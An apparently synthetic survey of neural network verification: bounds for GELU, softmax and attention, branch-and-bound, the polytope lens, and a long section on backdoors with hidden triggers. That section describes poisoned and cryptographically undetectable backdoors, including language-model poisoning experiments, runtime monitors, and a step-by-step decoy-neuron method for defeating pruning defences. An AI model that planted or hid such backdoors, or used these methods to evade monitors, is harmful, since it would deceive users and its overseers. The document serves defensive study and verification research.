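If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between −1 and 1, the chord 0.5·z + 0.341 bounds GELU from above, and the tangent at zero, 0.5·z, bounds it from below. The two lines are 0.341 apart. If a verifier splits the range at zero and draws new lines for each half, the gap falls to about 0.08. The same split would remove the gap entirely for ReLU, but for GELU some gap remains after any number of splits, so the verifier may never prove a property that holds with no margin.

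*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method built on such splits. GenBaB chooses a neuron by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. To save time, it recomputes only the lines directly after the split neuron and uses stored bounds to get from there to the input.

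Smooth activations have no obvious splitting point as a ReLU does, so GenBaB computes a lookup table of splitting points before verifying any images. For every pair of lower and upper limits between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, the table holds the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines on both sides of the split. For functions of two variables, such as a product, the steps are 0.1. The table took 82 seconds to compute for GELU and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and it can be reused for any number of images.

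Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to resist small changes to an image. They allowed changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and set a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest.

| Network | Images | Verified without splitting | Verified by GenBaB |
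|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 200 | 100 | 33 | 65 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

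Nearly all of the improvement on transformers came from splitting ReLUs, which these models use in their feed-forward layers. Without splitting, the verifier verified 22 of the 300 images. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, they verified 235. GenBaB, which also splits the products, exponentials and divisions, verified 242, only seven more. The ReLU-only method would have nothing to split in a model like GPT-2, which uses GELU instead.

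The gain from splitting also shrinks as the permitted change grows. On a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of verified images from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. On the smallest GELU network in the table above, 82 images were verified with the lookup table and 74 when always splitting in the middle. On the largest, GenBaB did no better than a simple version that split in the middle and used an older rule for choosing neurons.

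GenBaB also works when the property itself contains smooth functions. In one benchmark, a network computes a plan for the output of power stations, under constraints that involve sines and products. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 properties, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

### Bounding a product with two planes

To bound an attention score, a verifier needs linear bounds on products of the form q·k. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound the product from above:

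```
q*k <= 1 + q - k
q*k <= 1 - q + k
```

The first is exact when q = −1 or k = 1, and the second when q = 1 or k = −1. At q = 1 and k = −1, for example, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives the true value, −1. Using the smaller of the two at each point would give the tighter bound, but every product would then have two cases. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the number of planes would grow exponentially as the bounds pass through the network. Path explosion would return even though the product itself contains no branch.

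Their method, BuFFeT, writes the two cases with a ReLU. In this example, the smaller plane is

```
1 + q - k - ReLU(2*q - 2*k)
```

The verifier can then relax this ReLU like any other. Replacing it with one of CROWN's lower lines α·z gives a weighted average of the two planes. GenBaB takes a weighted average of the same two planes for products and uses gradients to choose the weights. BuFFeT can choose the line by a simple rule or by optimisation.

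Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with a 2020 verifier that always uses the same one of the two planes. They ran 140 tests on each of ten transformers that classify text by sentiment, including TinyBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. BuFFeT was more precise on most tests, especially with optimisation, but took longer.

### Tighter bounds on softmax

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, show how much precision a verifier can lose by bounding softmax one step at a time. With two scores, the first attention weight is 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the second score minus the first. Suppose that d lies between −2 and 2. At d = 0 the true weight is 0.5, and four methods give these upper bounds there:

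| Method | Upper bound at d = 0 |
|---|---|
| Largest weight anywhere in the range | 0.88 |
| One line for the exponential, another for the reciprocal | 0.91 |
| Exact exponential, chord for the reciprocal | 0.79 |
| Exact logarithm of the weight, chord for the final exponential | 0.67 |

The method with two lines is worse here than ignoring d, because the second line has to allow for the error of the first. The last two methods keep most of the curve and use a chord for only one step. Each gives a concave upper bound, so any tangent to it is also a valid upper bound and equals the concave bound where they touch. CROWN can use that tangent like any other line.

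Wei and colleagues tested these tangents on MNIST classifiers with attention layers. On the middle-sized of three networks, when each pixel could change by about five of 256 grey levels, the two-line method verified 30.0% of 500 test images and the best new bound verified 71.6%. On the largest network, with changes of six grey levels, they verified 1.6% and 11.6%.

The improvement was much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews. When each number in the word embeddings could change by 0.1, the share of verified reviews rose from 45.0% to 47.2%. With changes of 0.02, all the methods verified 68.8%. No single bound was always best, so the researchers suggest trying several.

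GenBaB later improved on the MNIST results for five grey levels. On the largest network, it verified 232 of the 500 images, up from 206. An attack had found counterexamples for only 18, so the robustness of about half the images remained unknown.

### The hard part of attention

Ataei proves that the product of query and key, rather than softmax, makes attention hard to certify. If the query is fixed, each score is affine in its key. When each key varies within a box or an ellipsoid, an algorithm can then compute the exact worst case for one attention head in polynomial time, even with softmax. If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens in boxes. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even finding a good approximation is hard.

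One practical exception is when an attacker can only replace tokens with others from a given list. The exact worst case for one head is then easy to compute for any query. This restriction suits text better than a box around a word's vector, since most points in the box don't correspond to any word.

Ataei also explains why bounds that treat one operation at a time stay loose. Linear terms from different operations can cancel, but curved terms can't, because the verifier has already replaced each curve with a line. For example, x² + (1 − x²) is always 1, but for x between −1 and 1 the best upper line for each part is the constant 1, so the upper bound on the sum is 2. In attention, the curved parts of the scores, the softmax and the products with the values can't cancel for the same reason.

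Ataei's own method puts all the products of one head into a single convex problem. When the permitted change is small, halving it cuts the method's error to about a quarter but only halves the range of possible outputs, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that range. On the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, the bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN. But each certificate covers only one head's contribution when its normalised input tokens change, not the effect of changes to the text through all 12 layers.

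### Which transformers have certificates

The complete transformers that have been certified are still small. The vision transformers that Shi and colleagues verified have one or two layers, and the proofs allow each pixel to change by one grey level out of 255. TinyBERT is probably the largest complete model in the experiments above. Liu and colleagues measured robustness as the largest change to selected word vectors that BuFFeT could certify.

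Even these small models cause reliability problems for the verifiers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report a fault in the competition version of Marabou on vision transformers, which contain products and softmax. Marabou passed these problems to the optimisation solver Gurobi, which sometimes returned that no counterexample existed when there should have been one. Shi and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in published results for a sigmoid network. Those results listed 96 of 100 images as verified by an earlier method based on Marabou, but an attack showed that at most 92 of these verification claims could be true.

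### The polytope lens

Networks with smooth activations don't have exact regions, but Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the geometry of regions can still help people understand what a network has learned. In a ReLU network, the polytopes are the activation regions, and they give each one a "spline code", the activation pattern of a chosen sequence of layers.

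They propose regions as an alternative to two more common units of explanation, single neurons and directions. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. In a purely linear network, multiplying a layer's values by a constant would not change the predicted class, but in a ReLU network it can switch later neurons on or off. When the researchers scaled up the hidden values for a photograph of a cougar, the network eventually labelled it a cheetah.

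Within one region, the network is affine, so a direction keeps the same effect on the output. An explanation in terms of directions may therefore stop working at the region's borders. Black and colleagues report that groups of neighbouring regions can have a single meaning even when a direction has several, and that the density of borders reflects the boundaries between meanings. The number of regions is a problem here too. They also acknowledge that regions are much harder to reason about than directions, and so must give better predictions to be worth using.

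Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for GELU and SiLU. The formula for GELU makes this plausible. ReLU multiplies z by exactly 0 or 1, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), which moves smoothly from 0 to 1. When z is far from zero, the neuron therefore behaves almost as if it had a phase. GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.05 when |z| > 2 and by at most 0.005 when |z| > 3. Near zero, the border between phases becomes a gradual transition.

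This approximation may be good enough to explain a network's behaviour, but a verifier has to include the approximation error in its bounds. Attention needs a separate argument, because Black and colleagues develop the geometry for networks without it.

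## Hidden triggers on rarely taken activation paths

A verifier that checks small changes to known inputs can miss a fault that appears only on very different ones. An attacker can plant such a fault. A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. If the trigger turns on neurons that ordinary inputs leave off, the input follows a rarely taken activation path. Malware analysts have long used symbolic execution to find program paths that run only when a trigger is present.

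### Triggers in malicious programs

Malicious programs often do nothing suspicious until a certain date or command. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig et al., 2008) gives the example of a worm with four nested if-statements, which attacks a website only if the clock shows 10:06 on 9 November. An analyst who ran it at a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of seeing the attack. With a symbolic clock, the path condition is day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11 and minute = 6, which a solver satisfies at once.

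The tool MineSweeper does not need a program's source code. The analyst chooses which inputs might contain the trigger, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. MineSweeper makes those inputs symbolic, runs everything else on concrete values, and explores the branches that depend on the symbolic inputs.

| Program | Source of the trigger | Branches that depend on it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
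| MyDoom, an email worm | clock | 11 | 28 min |
| NetSky, an email worm | clock | 6 | 9 min |
| Perfect Keylogger | window title | 2 | 2 min |
| TFN, a denial-of-service tool | network message | 14 | 21 min |

Brumley and colleagues confirmed that MineSweeper found all the known trigger behaviour in the first three programs. NetSky, for example, attacked on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning.

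At most one instruction in about 20,000 involved the trigger inputs, so there were few paths to explore. The keylogger was harder at first because its search for a keyword in the window title branched at every character. Brumley and colleagues solved this by replacing the search function with a summary. But in a ReLU network, nearly every neuron depends on the input, and the analyst rarely knows which part of the input might contain a trigger.

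*TriggerScope* (2016) combined symbolic execution with the reconstruction of path conditions to look for such triggers in Android apps. But *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) found no completely automated solution among the tools it reviewed.

### A neuron that random tests miss

Suppose that a network has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and that its first layer contains the neuron

```
h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + ... + x10 - 9.5)
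```

This neuron is on only if the inputs fall short of 1 by less than 0.5 in total. Such inputs fill one corner of the ten-dimensional cube, with a volume of 0.5^10/10!, or about 2.7 × 10^-10. A million random inputs have about one chance in 3,700 of turning the neuron on. A random input was about equally unlikely to cause the crash at x = 10 in the first example of symbolic execution.

One linear program finds the corner by maximising the pre-activation within the limits on the inputs. The maximum is 0.5, where all ten inputs are 1. If the network adds 100·h to the score of one class, that class gains 50 points at the corner and nothing on almost all other inputs. While the neuron is off, it contributes nothing to the gradient of the score, but following the gradient of the pre-activation still leads to the corner.

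Unlike the worm's attack, the effect starts gradually. If another class leads by 10 points, the label changes only when the ten inputs add up to more than 9.6, so the region shrinks to about a tenth of its volume.

The search is also easy because the neuron is in the first layer. A deeper neuron's pre-activation has a different affine expression on each path, so an exact search may have to consider many combinations of earlier phases. The tester must also recognise that something is wrong, since a neuron that rarely turns on may be harmless.

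Rarity also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. If the ten inputs were neighbouring pixels that always had the same brightness, and that brightness were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across images, the neuron would be on for 5% of them.

### Dormant neurons in backdoored networks

Some of the first backdoored networks contained neurons like this. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three attacks. In one, a face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The other triggers were a noise pattern for a speech recogniser and a sticky note on a traffic sign. In the face and speech networks, the triggers activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, as Gu and colleagues had already observed.

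A defender can therefore run the network on clean inputs, rank the neurons by their average output and remove the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Liu and colleagues removed neurons this way until accuracy had dropped by about 4%, which reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker who expects this defence can avoid it as follows.

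1. Train the network on clean data and remove the dormant neurons.
2. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data, which forces the normal behaviour and the backdoor to share the remaining neurons.
3. Put the removed neurons back as decoys, with lower biases so that they stay off on clean inputs.

The defender then removes the decoys first. On the face recogniser, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor.

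A trigger can activate a backdoor by changing how strongly a neuron is on, so the backdoor needs neither dormant neurons nor an activation pattern of its own. Suppose a neuron outputs between 1 and 2 on clean inputs, and the network changes the label if the output exceeds 4. A trigger that raises the output to 5 changes the label without switching any neuron on or off. A list of activation patterns would show nothing unusual, but a linear program for the pattern the trigger shares with clean inputs could still find the attack.

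Liu and colleagues responded by pruning the network and then fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on clean data. The table shows how often the attacks still worked.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
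| Speech | with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

According to Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone can fail because a neuron that is off on every clean input has zero gradient, so training leaves its weights unchanged. Pruning removes these neurons, and fine-tuning then changes the neurons that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, since fine-tuning alone eliminated the original face-recognition backdoor. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success, which makes a low attack success rate harder to reach.

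The defence has not stopped every later attack. In *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which uses a different trigger for each target class, pruning reduced accuracy on clean images more than it reduced the attack's success.

### Monitors for unseen activation patterns

A defender can watch for unusual activation patterns while the network is in use, instead of searching for a trigger in advance. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) take every training image that the network classifies correctly and record the phases in one layer near the output, with a separate list for each class. The monitor warns if the phases for a new image are not on the list for the predicted class.

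The monitor can tolerate a few differing phases. With 40 neurons and a tolerance of two, each recorded pattern also covers up to 820 others. Cheng and colleagues tested several tolerances on ordinary images that the network had not seen in training:

| Images | Tolerated differences | Images flagged | Flagged images with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
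| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST network mislabelled 1.19% of the images. The strictest monitor therefore caught about 69% of its errors and raised a false alarm on about 7% of the correctly classified images. With a tolerance of two, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

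An unseen pattern is therefore a weak sign of trouble. With no tolerance, the network had labelled about nine in ten flagged images correctly. A third of the ordinary traffic-sign images had unseen patterns, even though that monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

Monitoring the whole network would probably make this worse. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) reports that in well-trained networks, almost every linear region contains at most one training example. If almost every training image has its own pattern, a new image will usually have a pattern that did not appear in training.

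These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, and triggers may be harder to detect. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the network gives the poisoned images the attacker's labels. A monitor built from that data would count these images as correctly classified and record their patterns as normal. To avoid this, the defender needs clean data to build the monitor.

Later monitors record more than phases. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval its value falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey, also describes monitors that store the range of each neuron's values. Such monitors could detect a trigger that makes a neuron unusually active without changing its phase. But according to the survey, with several bits per neuron, the number of differing bits no longer has a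 physical meaning, which makes a sensible tolerance harder to choose.

### Proving that no small trigger exists

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a network has no backdoor triggered by a stamp of 3 × 3 pixels. The attacker places the stamp at the same position in every image. Its nine pixels can have any values, and an MNIST image has 676 possible positions for it.

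1. Choose a target label and a few random images.
2. At each position, let the nine pixels vary and keep the rest of each image fixed. Use DeepPoly to bound the network's outputs.
3. Ask a solver whether one choice of nine pixel values could give all the images the target label. If the bounds rule this out at every position, no stamp works on the whole batch.
4. Repeat with new batches, and use a statistical test to decide whether enough of them passed.

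Suppose some stamp worked on at least 90% of images. It would work on all five images in a random batch at least 0.9^5 = 59% of the time, so at most 41% of batches could pass in the long run. If clearly more than 41% pass, the tester has statistical evidence that no such stamp exists. On a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs, like DeepCheck's, getting this evidence took 95 batches for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

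The problem is manageable because only nine inputs vary at a time and the same stamp has to work on several images. A stamp that works on a single image often exists even in a network without a backdoor, since it is an ordinary adversarial example.

Pham and Sun first ran steps 2 and 3 on 51 MNIST networks, with one fixed batch of 100 images and each of the ten target labels. They verified 455 of the 510 cases, including all those for convolutional networks and for a network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Each case covers only the images in the batch that the network classifies correctly and that don't already have the target label. Verifying a case rules out only stamps that work on all of these images, so a stamp that fails on one of them could still be a very effective trigger.

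In tests on six small networks, with batches of five and a success rate of 90%, the full method verified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Checking one label took 32 minutes on average for the ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons, and almost six hours for the one with five layers of 50. Lowering the success rate to 80% made the proofs harder, and many cases ran out of time.

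At that lower rate, the method also found working stamps for two labels on a network that nobody had tampered with, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary arbitrarily from image to image, because ruling those out would be at least as hard as proving robustness to ordinary adversarial attacks.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

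It is not feasible to prove that a large language model never produces a harmful output, but one can try to estimate how likely that output is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers how often a model ranks one chosen token, a word or part of a word, as the most likely next token when the input texts come from a chosen distribution.

Random sampling works if the token comes first in at least about one in n texts, where n is the number of texts one can run. If the token comes first far less often, the count is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

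One way around this is to raise the required sum in stages, since the ten-input neuron's pre-activation shows how close an input comes to turning it on. About one input in 3.6 million has a sum above 9, and one in 1,024 of those has a sum above 9.5. Multiplying these two fractions gives the original 2.7 × 10^-10. With about ten smaller stages, each of which a tenth of the samples pass, a few thousand samples could replace billions, if one can generate new inputs within each stage.

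*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to language models, for probabilities between about 10^-5 and 10^-9. It also introduces a way to score the estimates, since an underestimate can hide a failure and an overestimate can cause a false alarm. Even very rare outputs matter because so many people use these models. At a probability of 10^-9 per query, a billion queries would produce the output once on average.

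However, such an estimate depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so a low probability on ordinary texts gives no protection. The tester also has to decide in advance which output to look for.

### Triggers protected by cryptography

Brumley and colleagues describe a trigger that their solver might not find:

```
if SHA1(x) == y: attack()
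```

SHA1 is a cryptographic hash function: it turns any input into a short string, called a hash, that is infeasible to reverse. Searching in stages also fails, because changing a single letter of x changes the hash completely, so no wrong input is recognisably close to the correct one. MineSweeper could still force the program into the branch to see what the attack does. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool that prevents this by encrypting the code inside the branch with a key derived from the correct input. The tool hid 87 of 92 triggers in seven malicious programs.

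Guessing can still succeed if there are few possible inputs. For example, a computer could quickly try all 525,600 minutes of the year on the worm's clock.

In this program, the analyst can see which branch to take but can't solve its condition, and there is no path explosion. In a ReLU network, the condition for any one path is a linear program, so a hash has to make the right path hard to find instead. ReLUs can compute a hash on inputs of 0 and 1, because ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and two ReLUs are enough for exclusive or, as in the earlier XOR network. A large enough network can therefore test whether its input has a given hash. Each activation pattern is easy to check, but finding the one that fires the trigger is as hard as reversing the hash. Merging the paths into one formula doesn't help, because the solver still has to reverse the hash.

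Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can use a digital signature scheme to give it a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only run the model. Undetectable here means that no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. The method works for any machine learning model.

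For certain methods that learn from random features, they also show that a backdoor can remain undetectable to someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. When a program uses a hash to hide the triggering input, an analyst can still see that the test is there, but with this second kind of backdoor, the analyst cannot tell that a backdoor exists. The result covers specific learning methods and does not show that every deep network could conceal a backdoor from someone who can inspect its weights.

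### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor that enters a model only through the labels of such examples cannot have cryptographic protection.

Successful poisoning produces a model that reacts to triggers and ignores other inputs, so the model has learned from labelled examples to tell the two apart. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can use the same procedure to train a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails. The defender gets another network rather than a readable rule, but doesn't have to search the activation patterns.

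Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker had one of two secrets:

- a position in the list, where a number of 512 or more makes the list a trigger
- 16 weights, which make the list a trigger if the weighted sum leaves a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognised new triggers of the first kind with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. For the second kind, every model's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples, with 82% to 87% accuracy on them, but had not learned the rule. Under both rules, half of all possible lists are triggers, so a trigger can be hard to learn without being rare.

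The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer.

The defender also needs representative examples of triggers, which are hard to get if the trigger is rare. Kaneko tested this with backdoors that fire only when a text contains all of k particular strings. A tool called Piccolo analysed the model and proposed likely triggers, which the defender labelled by running the model. When there were one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.
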